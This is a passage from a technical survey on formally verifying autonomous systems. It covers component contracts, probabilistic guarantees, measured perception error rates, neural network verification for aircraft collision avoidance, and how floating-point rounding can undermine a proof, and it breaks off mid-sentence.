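The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it required harder braking than the limits allowed. The developers had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, because they worried about false alarms and relied on the human operator to take over. The software did not sound an alert until that second ended, and then it planned only a gradual slowdown, since the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The operator had been looking down, towards a phone streaming a television show, until about a second before the crash. The car hit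 the woman at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB also criticised the company's safety culture and its oversight of its operators.

Verifying the decision-maker alone would probably have exposed part of this. A model checker given the requirement "if the software believes a collision is imminent, it brakes" would have returned the one-second suppression as a counterexample, and someone would have had to justify it. It would have found no violation in the preceding four seconds, when moderate braking could still have saved her, because the software did not yet believe that anything was entering the car's lane.

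### How contracts supply the premise

A contract can supply the missing premise by making another component guarantee it. The contract states that a component guarantees one property if another, its assumption, holds. In the obstacle example, the perception software would guarantee that it reports every obstacle within some distance, perhaps assuming daylight. The decision-maker would guarantee that it brakes on every report, and the brakes would guarantee that they stop the car within that distance if the road is dry. If every assumption is either another component's guarantee or a stated condition on the world, the contracts together imply a property of the whole car.

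Dennis sets out rules for such chains in the later *Verifying autonomous systems*, and applies them to a rescue rover that is more elaborate than the robot with nine squares. One of its agents chooses a target location, a planner works out routes to it, and a second agent selects a route and has it carried out. Each component's contract lists the components it takes input from, the variables it may change, its assumption and its guarantee. Two rules connect them:

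- If a component receives an input while its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output for which its guarantee holds. Any other fact that was true beforehand is still true, as long as it involves no variable that the component may change.
- If one component produces an output and a second takes its input from the first, the second receives an input.

The rover should go and recharge when it needs to. The argument starts from a moment when every route on offer is too long for the remaining battery charge:

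1. The route-selecting agent guarantees that it will then send a recharge message.
2. By the connection rule, the target-choosing agent receives the message.
3. That agent guarantees that the target is the charging position exactly when a recharge is needed. Its contract has no assumption, so nothing further has to hold.
4. The planner receives the new target and guarantees that every route it suggests passes through it. The planner may not change the target, so the target is still the charging position when the routes come out.
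5. The route-selecting agent receives these routes and guarantees to follow one to the charger.

So if a route to the charger exists, the rover eventually has a plan that leads there. The researchers proved the agents' properties with AJPF and the planner's with Event-B, a method for proving properties of mathematical models of software. They then combined these results using first-order logic.

Dennis points out that the target-choosing agent's contract covers all possible positions, but the AJPF proof covered only those that the analysts had built into the environment model. The rules also require an output "eventually" without setting a deadline, so they cannot be used to show that the rover sets off before its battery is empty.

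Deadlines have to be handled by another tool. Dennis describes a project on platoons, in which cars follow a lead vehicle closely and others may ask to join. The project used AJPF to prove that a car never starts to join if it never believes it has received the leader's confirmation. It used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks, to prove that if a car ever receives the leader's agreement, the car behind the gap has made room by increasing its distance from the car in front. Together these results are meant to show that no car starts to join before there is room. Combining them again requires assuming that a car that believes it has received a confirmation really has received one, which would be false if the message were corrupted or forged.

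Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, show how many tools a single robot can require. People on Earth make most decisions for the real Curiosity rover on Mars, and each message takes 4 to 24 minutes to arrive. The researchers took a simulation of the rover and added an agent, written in Gwendolen, that tours three waypoints, skips any with high radiation and should keep the arm and mast closed in strong wind. They then checked four parts separately:

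| Part | Tool | Example of what it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making agent | AJPF | Whenever the rover sets off for waypoint A, it eventually believes it is there |
| Interface between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Whenever software sends the arm a task, a result eventually comes back |
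| Assumptions about the surroundings | ROSMonitoring, while the rover runs | Wind and radiation readings are positive, and the rover counts conditions as fine when both are below 5 |

AJPF checks only agent programs, so it could not cover the messages. The rest of the software was written in C++ and Python, and Cardoso and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify directly. They built a separate model of the messages for FDR4 and used run-time monitors to check whether the system respected the assumptions in their models.

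Cardoso and colleagues left combining these results into one about the rover to future work. AJPF shows that the rover will believe it has reached waypoint A, and FDR4 shows that its components respond to each other, but no row in the table establishes the missing premise that the rover is at A when it believes it is. If the rover estimates its position by counting wheel turns and the wheels slip in sand, all three proofs still hold even though the rover is not at A.

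### Attaching probabilities to contracts

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does join such results and gives each one a probability. It accepts three kinds of evidence that a component meets its contract: a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, a set of simulated tests, or an assumption stated by the user. A proof counts as a probability of 1. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, the probability that both hold is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. With 0.96 and 0.99, for example, the result is 0.95. The rule allows for the worst case, in which the two kinds of failure never coincide and their probabilities add up, so it doesn't require failures to be independent.

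The main example is an emergency braking system that must keep a car at a safe distance from the one in front. Three sensors measure the distance, and a filter passes on the middle reading. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which uses machine learning, has no guarantee. When the radar and the laser are both accurate to within some margin, the filter's output is too, whatever the camera's reading, because the middle of three readings always lies within any range that contains two of them.

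Both guarantees applied in 35% of the scenes that the simulator generated, so the tool could rely on the proof there and use all its test time on the other 65%. Vin and colleagues assumed that full braking slows the car as required with a probability of at least 99%. After eight hours of testing, the tool established with 99.8% confidence that the whole system keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Without the sensor guarantees, eight hours of testing gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, which the better method passed within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the bound rose from 99.61% to 99.81%, which cuts the maximum failure rate by about half. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand, but Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes.

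A guarantee of 94.59% still allows up to one failure in about 18 scenes, far too many for a real car. Part of that shortfall comes from the limited number of tests. More testing would raise the bound, but never above the 99% assumed for the brakes. The sensors are a more serious limitation, because each simulated reading was the true distance with an artificial error added. The assumption that the car perceives what is in front of it is now stated explicitly and attributed to a manufacturer, which is an improvement, but the tool does not check it. Vin and colleagues state that their test results hold for the simulated system, and they leave the simulation gap, the difference between behaviour in a simulator and in the world, to future work.

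### Measuring how often perception is wrong

A manufacturer can plausibly guarantee the accuracy of a radar, but nobody offers such a guarantee for a neural network that interprets camera images. Researchers have therefore tried measuring the network's errors and calculating how they affect the whole system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. A simple controller then steers left, right or straight on. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

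They ran the network on 11,108 images for which they knew the right answer, and sorted the angles into three groups. The counts give these rates for the heading:

| True heading | Network reports straight | Network reports left | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

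A similar table covers distance from the centre line, in five groups. The network was most accurate when the aircraft was on the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute this to training data in which the aircraft mostly followed the line. The network was least reliable far from the line, where an aircraft most needs to recover. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network placed it on the centre line in 38% of images.

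The two tables replace the camera and the network in the model. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one and on chance. At each step, the model draws a reported position and heading at random, using the probabilities in the row for the true state. The controller chooses an action from that report, and the action moves the aircraft to a new true state. PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft ever breaks one of the two limits. The size of the network does not affect this calculation, because the model contains the tables in its place.

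According to the published probabilities, an aircraft that is on the line and pointing straight has a 61% chance of going straight on, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. It turns right mostly because the network wrongly reports that it is pointing left. After a right turn, the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing right. There is then a 3.7% chance that the next report makes the controller turn it further right, past the limit on heading. The chance of breaking the limit within two steps of a perfect start is therefore about 1% (0.27 × 0.037), even though the controller does exactly what its designers intended.

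Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard that inspects the network's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails this check, the system takes another. About 82% of the images passed, and on those the network's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. These modest gains have a larger effect in the closed loop, where the chance of breaking the heading limit within two steps falls to about 0.4%. For longer runs, PRISM also calculated lower error probabilities with the guard. A calculation over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. Confidence intervals, which allow for the limited number of images, were much harder to calculate, and the tool could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

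The model makes some favourable assumptions, such as treating successive pictures as independent. If the system gives up after ten failed checks in a row, the calculated chance of that is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in 100 million, but a dirty lens can spoil all ten pictures. The model also treats errors that never occurred in the test images as impossible. None of the 398 images from far to the left led the network to report a position to the right, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%.

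Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge a further assumption, that the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters for the same network, TaxiNet, in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of images in a bright data set but in only 53.87% in a dark one. A model built from equal numbers of both would use an accuracy of about 73%, which is too low for the bright images and too high for the dark ones.

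To fix this, they build a separate table, and so a separate Markov chain, for each condition. To analyse a bright stretch of taxiway followed by a dark one, they calculate the chance of failing in the bright stretch and where the aircraft is likely to be if it gets through. They use those likely positions as the starting point for the dark stretch. They also give rules that bound the chance of failure when the order of the conditions is not known in advance. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply images for each, so the analysis will miss any condition the expert leaves out, such as fog.

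### Why "sees correctly" resists specification

A proof that the network estimates position correctly would be better than a count of its mistakes, but it would need a specification, and nobody knows how to write one. TaxiNet's input is a 360-by-200-pixel picture in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. A specification would have to define which sets of 216,000 numbers show an aircraft two metres to the left of the line. The same position produces countless different pictures as the light, the weather and the state of the camera change. If engineers could write a formula that identified the right ones, they could use it instead of the network. They have only examples with known answers, and a finite set of examples does not define the correct answer for a new picture.

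Even the correct label for an object can be unclear. The Tempe software alternated between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object" for a person pushing a bicycle, and people might also disagree about the best label. But the label hardly matters for the decision to brake. The software needed to recognise that something would be in its lane in four seconds.

One response is to require only a limit on the error instead of correctness. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes "perception contracts", which specify how accurate the estimates must be for the rest of the system to stay safe. Watson and colleagues object that such a contract gives no measure of safety when the network breaks it, and a network that is wrong in 30% of images will break most contracts. Peper and colleagues are more concerned that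 the contract's assumptions may fail when the system moves to a new environment.

They therefore attach a second probability to the guarantee. They first build a model from data in one environment, with a range in place of each exact probability, and calculate the highest chance of failure that these ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the new error rates fall inside the old ranges. The result is a statement such as "with 95% confidence that the model fits this environment, the system is safe with a probability of at least 99%" (the figures are illustrative). If the new environment is very different, the confidence drops, and the operator knows not to rely on the 99%. Somebody has to gather data in the new environment before this confidence can be calculated.

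*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the other end, with the question of what the rest of the system needs. Let M₁ be the controller and the moving vehicle, and P the safety requirement. An algorithm first checks that M₁ satisfies P when perception is perfect, since otherwise no network could help. It then constructs the weakest assumption A, the one that rules out no more behaviour than it has to. For every possible perception component M₂:

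M₂ satisfies A if and only if M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

An assumption like this covers sequences of reports, whereas accuracy figures cover one report at a time. Sequences matter because some collision-avoidance networks that pass checks on single outputs still fail in the closed loop. In the taxiway model, a single false report that the aircraft is pointing left does no lasting harm if the next report is right. Two such reports in a row, both also placing the aircraft on the centre line, make it turn past the limit. The weakest assumption would forbid that pair but allow the single error. Engineers can state such an assumption without defining what a taxiway looks like, and can use it to train and test the network or to monitor its outputs at run time. They still need pictures of taxiways to measure how often the network violates it.

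## Verifying a trained network before deployment

Requirements for TaxiNet are hard to state because its inputs are pictures. In many smaller networks, each input is a physical quantity, such as a distance, an angle or a speed. Engineers can state requirements in terms of these quantities, for example that the network must command braking whenever the distance is below some value. A frozen network is a long but fixed formula, so software can prove that it meets the requirement for every input in a stated region.

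### Bounding each neuron and splitting cases

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A specification for a network of such neurons consists of an input region and an output requirement. The proof must show that every point in the region gives an output that meets the requirement. The points cannot all be tested one by one, because the region contains infinitely many of them (or, on a real computer, far too many).

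The basic technique is bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and calculates ranges that must contain the first layer's outputs. It then uses those ranges to calculate ranges for the second layer, and so on through the last layer. If every value in the final ranges meets the requirement, the proof is complete.

The calculated ranges are often too wide. A network with two neurons can compute the absolute value of a number:

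|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For x between −1 and 1, each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, so simple interval bounds give a maximum of 2, but the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although they are never both positive. A tool that relied on these bounds could not prove the true claim that the output stays below 1.5.

Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, which proves that the maximum is 1.

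Better bounds sometimes make a split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the two lines are added, so ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1. These bounds are formulas in the original inputs instead of pairs of numbers, so they preserve some of the connection between neurons. α,β-CROWN combines them with case splitting and runs on graphics processors. It came first in the 2025 contest for such tools, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

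Splitting can take a very long time because each neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative may need its own split. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most problems are much easier, because many neurons stay on one side of zero throughout the region and the tool can drop a case as soon as its bounds are good enough. One set of problems in the contest is deliberately made harder with a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer neurons that stay on one side. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown", which is evidence neither for nor against the property.

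### A one-neuron braking rule

Suppose that a single neuron decides when a car brakes. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, in hundreds of metres. The network calculates a score

s(d) = 1 − ReLU(2d − 1)

and the car brakes if the score is at least 0.7. The specification requires it to brake at every distance d from 0 to 0.6, that is, up to 60 metres. Bound propagation proves this in three steps:

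1. As d goes from 0 to 0.6, the sum 2d − 1 goes from −1 to 0.2.
2. ReLU(2d − 1) therefore lies between 0 and 0.2.
3. The score therefore lies between 0.8 and 1, always above 0.7.

If the specification went up to 0.7, the same steps would give a lowest score of 0.6, and the proof would fail. The property would also be false, because at d = 0.7 the score is exactly 0.6 and the car does not brake. In the earlier example with |x| and the limit of 1.5, the proof failed even though the property was true. A verifier has to distinguish these cases, so when its bounds are inconclusive, it tests individual inputs for a counterexample and splits the region further if it finds none.

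The proof uses the weight 2 and the bias −1, so it applies only to a network with those values. It also takes d as given, so the car needs a sensor contract guaranteeing that d is close to the true distance.

### From a lookup table to a network

Researchers have most often verified networks that choose manoeuvres to keep two aircraft apart. These networks derive from ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that the FAA has developed to succeed TCAS. ACAS Xa, for large crewed aircraft, issues vertical advisories such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", while ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, advises turns. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

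ACAS X makes its decisions with a table of scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain how engineers calculate one. They describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. A near collision carries a large penalty, and an alert to the pilot a small one. The score of action a in state s is

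Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. R is the immediate reward, T is the probability of reaching s′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of acting as well as possible afterwards. A computer starts with every score at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle.

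In flight, the system interpolates between the table's entries and picks the action with the highest score. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, count 29,212,664 interpolation regions in the core table, which lead to at least half a trillion cases. They consider it infeasible to verify the table directly.

The ACAS Xu table is awkwardly large for the memory of certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate an early version of it, which cut the storage by a factor of about 1,000. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two similar open systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. The VerticalCAS table has 36.4 million states and takes up 1.22 gigabytes, while the nine networks that replace it need 103 kilobytes. These networks choose the same advisory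 as the table 94.9% of the time, and the HorizontalCAS networks match their table 97.9% of the time. The remaining differences may be harmless, but they mean that safety evidence for the table doesn't carry over to the networks.

The networks that researchers have analysed are an early prototype for ACAS Xu and the imitations that Julian and Kochenderfer made for research. None of them is the fielded system. ACAS Xa, an international standard, uses the table. Neither a collision found in one of these networks nor a proof about one shows whether the equipment that aircraft carry is safe.

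### Proofs about a single decision

The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two speeds. It outputs a score for each of the five advisories, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right and "clear of conflict", meaning that no action is needed.

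Reluplex, a tool from 2017, made these networks a standard test. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities, to handle ReLUs. The tool searches for an input in the stated region that violates the property, and it splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. One property was that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left.

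The original test set has ten properties, which make 186 separate problems because four of them apply to all 45 networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. The 2025 contest allowed 116 seconds for each problem.

Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks because each concerns only a single decision. The system makes a new decision every second. It might order a left turn, then a right, then another left, each defensible alone, and still keep the aircraft on a collision course. A proof has to cover the closed loop to rule this out.

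### Following every encounter forwards

The method that Julian and Kochenderfer used resembles model checking, with small regions in place of single states:

1. Divide the space of possible encounters into cells.
2. For each cell, use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue anywhere inside it.
3. Calculate which cells the aircraft could reach one second later by following any of those advisories.
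4. Repeat from the newly reached cells until a near collision appears or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

The method assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, so it overestimates what can happen. If it finds no near collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions. Any near collision it does find may be real or may result from the overestimate.

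For VerticalCAS, with an intruder in level flight, the analysis found no reachable near collision. It used 653,600 cells and about five and a half hours of processor time. The set of reachable cells stopped changing 29 seconds after the moment when the aircraft could lose horizontal separation, so the result holds for all later times. The proof held when pilots' acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not when it differed by 6.

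A three-second delay in the pilot's response can leave the pilot following outdated advice. Suppose the intruder is slightly higher and the network advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft climbs past the intruder's altitude, the network reverses its advice, and the pilot is again following the old instruction. Julian and Kochenderfer added a simple rule in conventional logic around the network to prevent a second reversal, and the proof then succeeded. The fault would have been hard to remove by changing the network's weights.

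Proving HorizontalCAS safe took 227 hours of processor time. The proof fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, and it assumed exact turn rates. To allow for small variations in the turn rates, Julian and Kochenderfer had to retrain the networks to give alerts more readily. They could not prove safety when the two speeds were equal, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5% of the distance.

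This kind of analysis counts a near collision as reachable however unlikely it is. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) instead calculate an upper limit on its probability. They give each possible acceleration a probability, including a 20% chance that the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction after an alert, and they assume the worst advisory and the worst next cell when several are possible. They use small cells only near the boundaries where the network's advice changes. Finding the possible advisories this way took 656 seconds, against an estimated 16,000 with cells of equal size. The number of cells can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which rules the method out for networks that read images.

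### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that carried out every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. A real system would face much harder conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

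They avoided reasoning about neurons by rounding the inputs before the network receives them, at first to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The rounded network has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can run it on each one that matters. The search starts from a small set of near-collision states and calculates exactly where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible advisory. It runs the networks on those earlier states, discards any in which they would have issued a different advisory, and repeats the process from the states that remain. If the search reaches a separation of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, a near collision can develop from an ordinary start. If no earlier states remain before the search reaches that distance, the rounded system is safe.

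The near-collision states formed 1,267,200 such sets, and the search usually found a complete path to a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In one, the intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The network causes the danger by ordering a turn back into that path.

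Many of the unsafe encounters involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried restricting the speeds. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes. That range is less than a fifth of the speeds the system was designed for, and even its lower end, about 1,100 kilometres per hour, is faster than an airliner normally cruises. At 964 feet per second, they found another near collision in the original system. Restricting the intruder to low speeds didn't remove the problem either. In one long encounter with an intruder at 390 feet per second, the switch from a left turn to a right turn that made the encounter unsafe came just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

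Random simulation was much less effective at finding these cases. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near collisions when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07, or roughly one in 21 million encounters, when their altitudes were converging. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no near collision involved an aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

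These results are compatible with the proof for HorizontalCAS. Julian and Kochenderfer analysed different networks and fixed the speeds so that the intruder was always slightly slower. Most of the problems in the prototype came from much faster intruders.

### Proofs without a time limit

Many closed-loop tools calculate what can happen over a fixed period, often a few seconds. That is too short for a system such as cruise control, which must stay safe for the whole journey, however long it lasts. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety for unlimited time by separating the physics from the network.

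Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that include continuous motion. The formula [α] ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the program α, which may contain choices, loops and differential equations. For a car closing on the one in front, the requirement is:

start → [(control; motion)\*] gap > 0

There is still a gap between the cars after any number of rounds of control followed by motion, whichever permitted state they start from. The star stands for this repetition.

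At first, "control" is not a network but a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions. A simplified example shows how it works. Let v be the speed at which the gap closes, B the braking deceleration and T the time between decisions. From the moment the car brakes, the gap shrinks by a further v²/2B. The envelope always permits braking, and it permits the car to hold its speed only if

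gap > vT + v²/2B

With v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 1 second, the gap must exceed 10 + 10 = 20 metres. If the car then holds its speed for one second, more than 10 metres remain, enough to stop. So if the gap exceeds v²/2B at one decision, it also exceeds v²/2B at the next, and by induction at every later one. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can check such an argument once, before anyone trains a network.

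The remaining step is to show that, in every state where the gap exceeds v²/2B, the network chooses an action that the envelope permits. A network verifier can check this because it involves only a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs, not motion over time. If the check succeeds, the envelope's safety proof also applies to the network, for unlimited time. However, most verifiers accept only linear conditions, and v² is not linear. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, pass the resulting problems to an existing verifier, and check every counterexample against the exact formula to discard false alarms.

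They applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. Earlier research had already proved an envelope for vertical manoeuvres. For intruders in level flight, the results depended on the previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
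| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

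In one counterexample, the network first advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then to descend at the same rate. A near collision follows six seconds later. The analysis ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, so a network listed as "safe" in the table could still fail to give a needed warning. When Teuber and colleagues also allowed intruders that were climbing or descending, they found counterexamples for the two "safe" networks as well.

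Julian and Kochenderfer had proved their VerticalCAS networks safe for level intruders. Their proof is compatible with the counterexamples that Teuber and colleagues found, because the earlier networks were smaller and the proof covered only situations that the networks' own advice could lead to from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues start from every state in the safe envelope, whether or not the network would ever bring the aircraft there. Their test is stricter, and some of the counterexamples may never arise in practice, but it gives more protection if something outside the model, such as a brief sensor fault, puts the aircraft in an unexpected position.

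Teuber and colleagues used the same method to prove that a network for steering an airship in wind was unsafe in large parts of its input region. The network performed very well on average but could not cope with certain unlikely gusts, a weakness they discovered only through verification.

An envelope that assumes the intruder flies straight or level is of limited use when the intruder's pilot also reacts. Cleaveland and colleagues model ACAS X encounters as two-player games, with one player flying the aircraft and the other the intruder. Using differential game logic, an existing extension of differential dynamic logic, they prove conditions under which the aircraft always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the intruder does within stated limits on its acceleration. The limits are necessary because no strategy can escape a more manoeuvrable intruder that is determined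 to collide. These proofs concern the advisories themselves and involve no network, but the method of Teuber and colleagues starts from verified regions of this kind.

### How large a network the tools can handle

The 2025 contest that Kaulen and colleagues report compared seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The networks differed enormously in size, and so did the input regions:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Input region for one proof |
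|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu prototype | 13,000 | ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | one picture, with each colour value changed by up to 1/255 of its range |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | one picture, with between one and all 150,528 values changed slightly |

The largest number in the table therefore does not measure what engineers can verify for an autonomous system. A proof about one picture shows that almost identical pictures get the same label, but it does not apply to the next picture the camera takes. Teuber and colleagues also note that some tools handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs but cover only a tiny part of the input space. The largest network they verified over its full input region had 270 ReLUs. The vision transformers were also deliberately small, because transformers are hard to verify, and they classified only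 about 60% of ordinary test pictures correctly.

One set of problems in the contest works around the lack of a specification for images. It joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network takes four numbers as input: the aircraft's position, its heading and two that vary the surroundings. Engineers can state requirements in terms of position and heading, and a verifier can check them. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it applies to a real taxiway only to the extent that those images resemble what a real camera would capture there.

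Closed-loop problems are harder, and their networks are smaller. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) compared four tools on 12 systems, including a quadrotor, a cruise control and a spacecraft that docks with another. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The 12 systems gave 23 problems. At least one tool proved the requirement in 14 and found a violation in seven. No tool solved the other two as stated. One was a pole-balancing problem, which a tool called CORA solved after its developers shrank the range of starting positions and speeds. The other was the docking problem, which has a curved safety condition. The set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025, though one tool, JuliaReach, had become much faster on several of them.

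Eight of the 23 problems concern VerticalCAS. They start with the intruder about 130 feet below a descending aircraft and require the two to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The tools proved this for a descent of 19.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. At 22.5, the result depended on how the pilot accelerates. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so a violation here is not yet a near collision. The tools needed less than a second for each case, but each case covers only a four-foot range of starting altitudes.

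Training can make a network much easier to verify. In a navigation problem where a robot must pass an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds, the verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network trained in the ordinary way. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a network of the same size trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points. Such a network responds more evenly to small changes in its input, so the bounds computed during verification stay narrow.

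### Why the deployed arithmetic matters

Most of these proofs treat weights and inputs as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers in cars and aircraft usually use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits (about seven decimal digits for 32-bit numbers). The deployed network therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof.

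Rounding could make the braking rule fail despite the proof. Suppose a programmer adds 16,777,216 to 2d and then subtracts it again before subtracting 1. Over the real numbers this changes nothing, so the proof that the score is at least 0.8 still holds. At d = 0.6, the first sum should be 16,777,217.2, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are two apart, so the computer stores 16,777,218. After the subtractions, the result is 1 instead of 0.2, so the score is 0 instead of 0.8 and the car does not brake.

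Training would rarely produce numbers so badly matched in size. Ordinary rounding errors are far smaller and matter mainly when the proof has almost no margin. The original braking rule has a margin of 0.1, about a million times the typical rounding error in such a short calculation. But a collision-avoidance network picks the advisory with the best score, and near the boundary between two advisories the scores are almost equal, so a tiny error can change the advisory from a left turn to a right turn. The order of the additions also affects the rounding, so the same weights can give different answers on different processors.

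The verifier is also a program and makes rounding errors. Bak and Tran note that such numerical problems can make verification tools unsound, meaning that a tool may report a proof of something false. Some tools guard against this, including PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 contest and calculates bounds that remain valid despite rounding. The contest also deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one. One set of problems consists entirely of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so any tool that reports a proof there almost certainly has a bug.

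Bak and Tran's own method largely avoids the difficulty because it runs the network instead of reasoning about it. If engineers keep the input rounding in the deployed system and run the tests on the same processor and software as the aircraft, the tests use the same arithmetic that will choose the turns in flight. This works only when there are few enough inputs for a computer to try every combination of their rounded values.

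## Why a design-time proof lapses when the system learns

Rounding makes a deployed network differ very slightly from the one in the proof. Learning can make it differ a great deal. A design-time proof about a network establishes a statement of the form

N(θ) in E ⊨ φ

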